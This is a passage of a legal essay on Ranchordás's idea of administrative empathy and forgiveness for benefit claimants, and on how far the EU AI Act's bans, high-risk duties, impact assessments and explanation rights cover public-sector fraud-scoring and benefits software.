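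In France she would probably repay 200 euros and pay no penalty, if she had not broken the same rule before. It would not matter that the software had flagged her, as long as she corrected the record within the period the agency gave her. If the agency demanded the whole 3,200 euros, she could argue that the other 3,000 was a benefit due to her and that taking it away amounted to a sanction. If she had also reported late the previous year, she could well lose the protection.

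Under the duty Ranchordás proposes, the agency would have to ask why she was late. Her son's illness would very likely count as an exceptional circumstance, even if it was her second late report. The agency could excuse the delay, give her time to obtain a letter from the hospital and hear her in person. It would also have to prove that she meant to deceive it, which would be difficult because she had reported the income herself. She would probably still owe the 200 euros, although Ranchordás does not say whether forgiveness extends to money that a person was never entitled to. If the statute demanded all 3,200 euros, the agency could not waive the rest on its own authority.

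If her son had been healthy and she had merely forgotten, the French rule would still protect her, but Ranchordás's duty would leave her with whatever the ordinary law provided. A legislature could sensibly adopt both, protecting people automatically after a first mistake and assessing later mistakes individually.

### Objections to empathy in law

If officials forgive mistakes, two parents who report the same income equally late may receive different decisions. Beck and Ranchordás admit that forgiving the first mistakes of people who have not mastered the national language, for instance, could create new inequalities and invite abuse. The principle that ignorance of the law is no excuse may lack empathy, but it guarantees formal equality. They answer that treating everyone identically can preserve inequality when people start from very different positions. This is persuasive when the people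 treated differently also differ in their ability to comply. But officials still have to establish that ability, and someone with a diagnosis and a social worker can prove their difficulties far more easily than someone with an undocumented disability.

Critics also fear legal uncertainty, because nobody can predict which excuses an official will accept. Ranchordás replies that forgiveness should remain limited and rest on evidence, and that authorities will need guidance on when to apply it. Ring, the second Jotwell reviewer, doubts that an authority can forgive individuals without creating many exceptions. Ring thinks the danger would be smaller if legislators put more of the empathy into the rules in advance, for example with a right of appeal for listed categories of hardship. A list would make decisions more predictable, but it would still need a general clause to cover hardships that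 nobody foresaw.

The risk of favouritism is harder to dismiss. Ranchordás acknowledges that decision-makers could abuse empathy and that it could lead to corruption and nepotism. Officials may also find it easier to sympathise with people like themselves. She cites a study by Glynn and Sen, who found that American judges with daughters voted in a more feminist fashion on gender issues than judges who had only sons. She again answers that institutions can regulate how officials use empathy. Beck and Ranchordás describe a training programme in Bangladesh in which senior officials try to use public services outside their own field without their usual privileges. Such training may well produce better forms, but it would do less to stop an official from favouring a relative. To prevent that, an authority would need written reasons and checks on who receives leniency.

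Ranchordás says the objection that empathy widens officials' discretion is only partly true. The legal limits on discretion also affect how officials use empathy, and American agencies can already decline to enforce the law in special circumstances. A duty of empathy with stated conditions could make decisions easier to check where officials have that power, but if a statute gives them no choice, the duty would either widen their discretion or achieve very little.

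Beck and Ranchordás add that overworked officials may lack the capacity for empathy, that constant exposure to other people's suffering exhausts them, and that help can become patronising. They also warn that attention to individual cases can hide a fault in the whole system. This last danger matters most for automated decisions. If Michigan had merely excused the wrongly accused people who came forward, MiDAS would have kept wrongly flagging others.

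### Whether the proposal became narrower

In 2024 Ranchordás argued that government cannot make citizens more visible simply by granting many exceptions or extending deadlines. She wrote that tailor-made solutions should stay exceptional and proportionate, and that a more human government does not mean "endless exceptions". At first sight this conflicts with the 2022 proposal, which included excused deadlines and extra time.

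The two texts are mostly compatible. The 2022 article had already ruled out regular exceptions, so an authority that occasionally excuses a seriously ill person would satisfy both. But the emphasis changed in the 2024 chapter, which does not develop a duty to forgive and concentrates on human contact, assessments of a system's effects on rights, and procedures for contesting automated results. These measures deal better with system errors, because a person accused by a faulty program needs a correction. They do less for the mother in the example, because her record was accurate and her only mistake was reporting the change late.

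Beck and Ranchordás move further from individual forgiveness by presenting empathy as a public value, a basic ideal like fairness or transparency that guides both the attitudes of officials and the aims of public authorities. No single public value always comes first, so empathy has to compete with efficiency and consistency. They answer the charge of inconsistency by saying that empathy should guide policy broadly, rather than be applied narrowly to single cases. This answers the objection, but largely by giving up the practice that provoked it, since forgiving a mistake is always a decision about a single case. In their conclusion, they leave some room for forgiveness by allowing tailored assessment "when required", but they don't say when that would be.

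## Whether the EU AI Act is enough for the public sector

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to public authorities as well as companies. It bans a few uses of AI and imposes detailed duties on a list of high-risk ones. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service. Others fall on the deployer, such as a benefits agency that uses the system. Ranchordás commented on the Act while legislators were negotiating it.

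### What Ranchordás wrote about the drafts

In 2021 the European Commission proposed banning several practices, including social scoring by public authorities. In 2022 Ranchordás welcomed the proposed bans as a first step.

Ranchordás had already examined another part of the proposal, regulatory sandboxes, in her 2021 article *Experimental Regulations for AI*. In a sandbox, a regulator supervises a few selected projects as they test new technology, and helps them by waiving some rules, advising on compliance or adapting enforcement. The idea comes from financial technology. She explored the benefits of sandboxes for AI, but thought that scholars had neglected their legal, methodological and ethical difficulties.

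The Act generally requires informed consent when a provider tests a high-risk system on real people outside a sandbox. This raises one of the ethical difficulties a benefits agency would face, because claimants may doubt that they can refuse a request from the agency that pays their rent.

In the 2024 chapter, Ranchordás describes the AI Act, EU data protection law and the Digital Services Act (which regulates online platforms) as parts of a European constitutional framework that limits private power and protects fundamental rights. But she also warns that when software does most of the preparatory work, administrative law is reduced to verifying risk assessments and other predictions, and she notes that the AI Act itself regulates AI according to risk. Groups stigmatised by a prediction may never recover, whatever legal procedure follows.

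This warning conflates two kinds of risk. An agency uses a fraud score to rank people by risk, whereas the Act classifies systems by risk and gives the agency more duties when it uses a high-risk one. The warning still applies if supervisors check an agency's paperwork about a system but nobody checks what happened to the people it flagged.

Searches found no later text in which Ranchordás assesses the adopted Act, on the academic blog Verfassungsblog or elsewhere.

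### What became of the fraud-prediction ban

A footnote in the 2024 chapter quotes an amendment that the European Parliament approved in June 2023, after European debate about the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The amendment, which was only Parliament's negotiating position, called for a ban on systems that predict criminal or administrative offences from people's profiles, and it expressly mentioned fraud prediction.

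The adopted ban is much narrower. Article 5(1)(d), which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits AI that predicts the risk of a person committing a criminal offence solely from profiling or from personality traits. It omits the words about administrative offences and fraud prediction, so the ban does not apply where the law treats an overclaim as an administrative offence. Even where an overclaim is a crime, an agency can argue that its score also uses a mismatch in employment records and so does not rely solely on a profile.

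Parliament's version might not have applied to a benefits agency either, because the passage Ranchordás quotes concerns systems used by law enforcement authorities or on their behalf.

The ban on social scoring may be more useful to claimants. Article 5(1)(c) prohibits scoring people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. A fraud score built on claimants' social media habits could well break this rule. The ban would be harder to use against a score built on their earlier benefit claims.

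### Which of an agency's programs the Act covers

Suppose an agency that pays housing benefit uses three programs. A calculator applies the legal formula to each applicant's income and rent. A fraud model, trained on past investigations, scores every claimant, and officials investigate those with the highest scores. A web portal takes applications and delivers decisions.

The calculator is almost certainly outside the Act. Under Article 3(1), an AI system infers from its input how to generate an output, and the Act's introductory recitals exclude systems that automatically apply rules defined solely by people. Australia's automated welfare debts and the fraud notice in the dormant account came from such rules. The boundary is less clear for software that reasons from encoded expert knowledge, which the recitals count as AI.

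This exclusion matters because, as Ranchordás notes, most public-sector systems are rule-based. Much of the automation she writes about therefore falls outside the Act. The EU's data protection rule on solely automated decisions still applies to the calculator, since that rule does not depend on the technique used.

The Act also does not cover an ordinary web portal, even if half the applicants cannot use it. If the agency adds an AI chatbot, Article 50 requires the provider to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. The article does not entitle them to speak to a human instead.

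The fraud model is a strong candidate for the high-risk list in Annex III. Point 5(a) covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The model selects files to help find payments to revoke or reclaim, which supports classifying it as high-risk, although the agency might argue that point 5(a) doesn't cover selection alone because officials still decide eligibility.

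The agency could not avoid the high-risk classification by pointing to the officials' involvement. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose falls within the list. Human involvement can help show that a system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, which is a ground for exemption under Article 6(3). A program that sorts incoming letters by subject might qualify, but the fraud model would not, because systems that profile people are excluded from the exemption.

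Under the draft guidelines that the European Commission published for consultation in May 2026, the Commission would also assess a model as one system if an agency splits it into several modules that together influence a decision. An authority that outsources the work to a company would remain within the list, which covers systems used on a public authority's behalf. However, the provider assesses for itself whether an exemption applies, subject to documentation and registration, and the guidelines are not final.

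The Act treats tax authorities differently. Its recitals state that AI intended for their administrative proceedings should not count as a law enforcement system, and Annex III has no entry for taxation. A model that selects income tax returns for an ordinary audit will therefore usually fall outside the high-risk rules, even though a wrong tax assessment can ruin a self-employed person financially, just as a wrong benefits decision can ruin a claimant.

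The Dutch childcare allowance is a less obvious case because the tax authorities paid it. But point 5(a) depends on what the system is for, not on which authority uses it, so a model that scored applications for the allowance would probably be high-risk today if the allowance counts as an essential benefit.

### What the agency must do with its fraud model

The provider has to examine the training data for possible bias, document the model and design it so that people can supervise it. Under Article 14, supervisors must be able to understand the model's limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard or reverse its output. Under Article 26, the agency must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

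These rules answer part of Ranchordás's criticism of officials who rubber-stamp a result. An official who may not depart from the score lacks the required authority, and one with five minutes for a complicated file arguably lacks the required support. But the Act sets no minimum review time or staffing level. It generally requires two qualified people to confirm a match before an authority acts on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, but it has no such rule for decisions to stop a family's income.

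The agency must also monitor the model, tell claimants that it uses the model in decisions about them, and ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Six months is short for benefits disputes. Some Dutch parents spent years trying to find out why they were under suspicion, and by then an agency that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted them.

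In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which changed two relevant duties. One was every deployer's duty to ensure that its staff had a sufficient level of knowledge about AI. Deployers must now take measures to support the development of that knowledge, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level. The stricter rule for people who supervise high-risk systems remains.

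The amendments also allow deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could do this under the Act. An agency could use the data to check whether its model flags one ethnic group more often than others, which is very difficult without it. But by its own terms, the new provision does not oblige deployers to check for bias.

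Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. The agency has to describe:

- how, for how long and how often it will use the model
- which groups the model is likely to affect, and what harm it could do them
- how people will supervise it
- what the agency will do if the harm occurs, including its internal governance and complaint procedures

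It must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but does not need its approval. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment or on one the provider carried out.

The 2026 amendments let the agency incorporate or refer to parts of its data protection impact assessment. They also require the EU's AI Office to produce a template questionnaire, "including through an automated tool". These changes will save work where the two assessments overlap, but they also make it easier for an agency to treat the exercise as filling in a form.

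If a decision based on the model's output goes against a claimant, Article 86 gives them the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the claimant must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Stopping someone's housing benefit would easily qualify. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

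### When the duties begin

The duties for systems on the Annex III list were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027. The standards bodies missed deadlines for the technical standards in April and August 2025, and had published one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

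Older systems have more time to comply. If the agency introduces its fraud model before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change the design, it has until 2 August 2030. The grace period applies to a type and model of system, so the agency could buy another unchanged copy in 2028 and keep the later deadline. This gives authorities a reason not to improve an old model, since doing so might bring the duties forward. The bans apply regardless of a system's age.

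The right to an explanation in Article 86 formally took effect on 2 August 2026 because the article is outside the postponed chapter. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify them do not apply until December 2027. A claimant who asked for an explanation under Article 86 today would therefore have a weak case, and the ordinary duty to give reasons is a safer basis for the request.

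### How the rules compare with Ranchordás's demands

Ranchordás has not compared the adopted Act with her own proposals, so the comparison here is an interpretation of the two.

The Act does very little to ensure contact between claimants and officials. It requires an official to oversee the software, but not to speak to the claimant. The official could read every score carefully and never learn that a man's employer entered the wrong start date. The Act also requires that claimants be told about the model, but it does not specify a letter or a phone call, so they may only get a message in an online account.

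The Act does more for contestation. From an explanation of the fraud model's role, a claimant could learn that a high score prompted the investigation, which the agency's ordinary reasons might leave out. Anyone who suspects a breach can also complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority can act against an unlawful system, but it does not hear benefits appeals, and each member state decides how far the authority may fine public bodies. The claimant still has to use national administrative law to recover the money. The complaint procedures that Article 27 requires the agency to describe come closest to the internal contestation Ranchordás wants, though nothing obliges the agency to check a result against a separate investigation.

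The Act does not provide for forgiveness. It regulates how an authority builds and uses a system, but leaves the consequences of a citizen's mistake to other law. If a model correctly detects that a mother reported extra income four months late, it has worked as intended. Even a carefully tested and supervised model could have enforced the Dutch repayment rule in full.

The Act comes closest to Ranchordás's proposals on impact assessments. Article 27 makes them compulsory and requires them to consider the groups a system may harm. But the assessments that Ranchordás proposed would also cover digital exclusion. An assessment of the fraud model starts with the claimants it scores, so it would miss people who gave up on the web portal before making a claim. The Act does not require an assessment of the portal.

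Administrative empathy would also require the agency to ask such people for their views. The Act's recitals suggest that deployers could involve representatives of the affected groups, but Article 27 does not oblige them to. An agency can therefore assess the effect on people with poor literacy without consulting any of them.

Legislators could close much of this last gap by extending the assessment to every digital service that people need to claim a benefit, whatever technique it uses, and by requiring agencies to consult people who struggle with such services. Doing this for every new form would be expensive for a small municipality. A threshold based on what people stand to lose would be more sensible, and Ranchordás's idea of a life-changing transaction could serve as that threshold.

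### Whether the Act brings other EU rights with it

Legal scholars disagree about how disappointing the Act is. *The AI Act from the Perspective of Administrative Law* accepts that it may disappoint at first, but argues that this impression is incomplete. Kastanas and Pavlidis (2025), in *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*, examine how the Act interacts with administrative discretion, the duty to state reasons and proportionality. Article 86 plainly supports the duty to state reasons. The Act offers much less on proportionality, since its duties for high-risk systems do not settle whether an authority may reclaim a whole year's allowance because of a small error.

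Other EU law, including the Charter of Fundamental Rights, might help, but many national welfare decisions fall outside its scope. Fink, writing on Verfassungsblog (2025), argues that the Act brings a national activity within the scope of EU law only if a specific provision regulates that activity in a significant way. Whether a provision does so depends on the authority's role in the system's life cycle and on the system's risk class.

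This argument is promising for the housing agency's fraud model because Articles 26, 27 and 86 regulate in some detail how a public deployer uses such a model. If that is enough to bring the dispute within EU law, a claimant could invoke the Charter's rights to equality and an effective remedy, as well as the general principles of good administration. Otherwise, national law alone would govern the dispute. Access to these rights and principles could matter more to the claimant than any single duty in the Act.

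The Act would give no such help to the claimant harmed by the calculator. Two neighbours could lose the same benefit through errors by the same agency and have different rights, because one error came from a trained model and the other from a formula. This distinction may have merits as a way of limiting EU law, but it is hard to defend from the citizen's side.

Fink also points out that authorities often use AI within long procedures governed mainly by national law, such as the allocation of public benefits. A court might hold that EU law governs the agency's use of the score but not the later order to repay. That distinction would have been decisive for the Dutch parents, whose debts came from a national statute.
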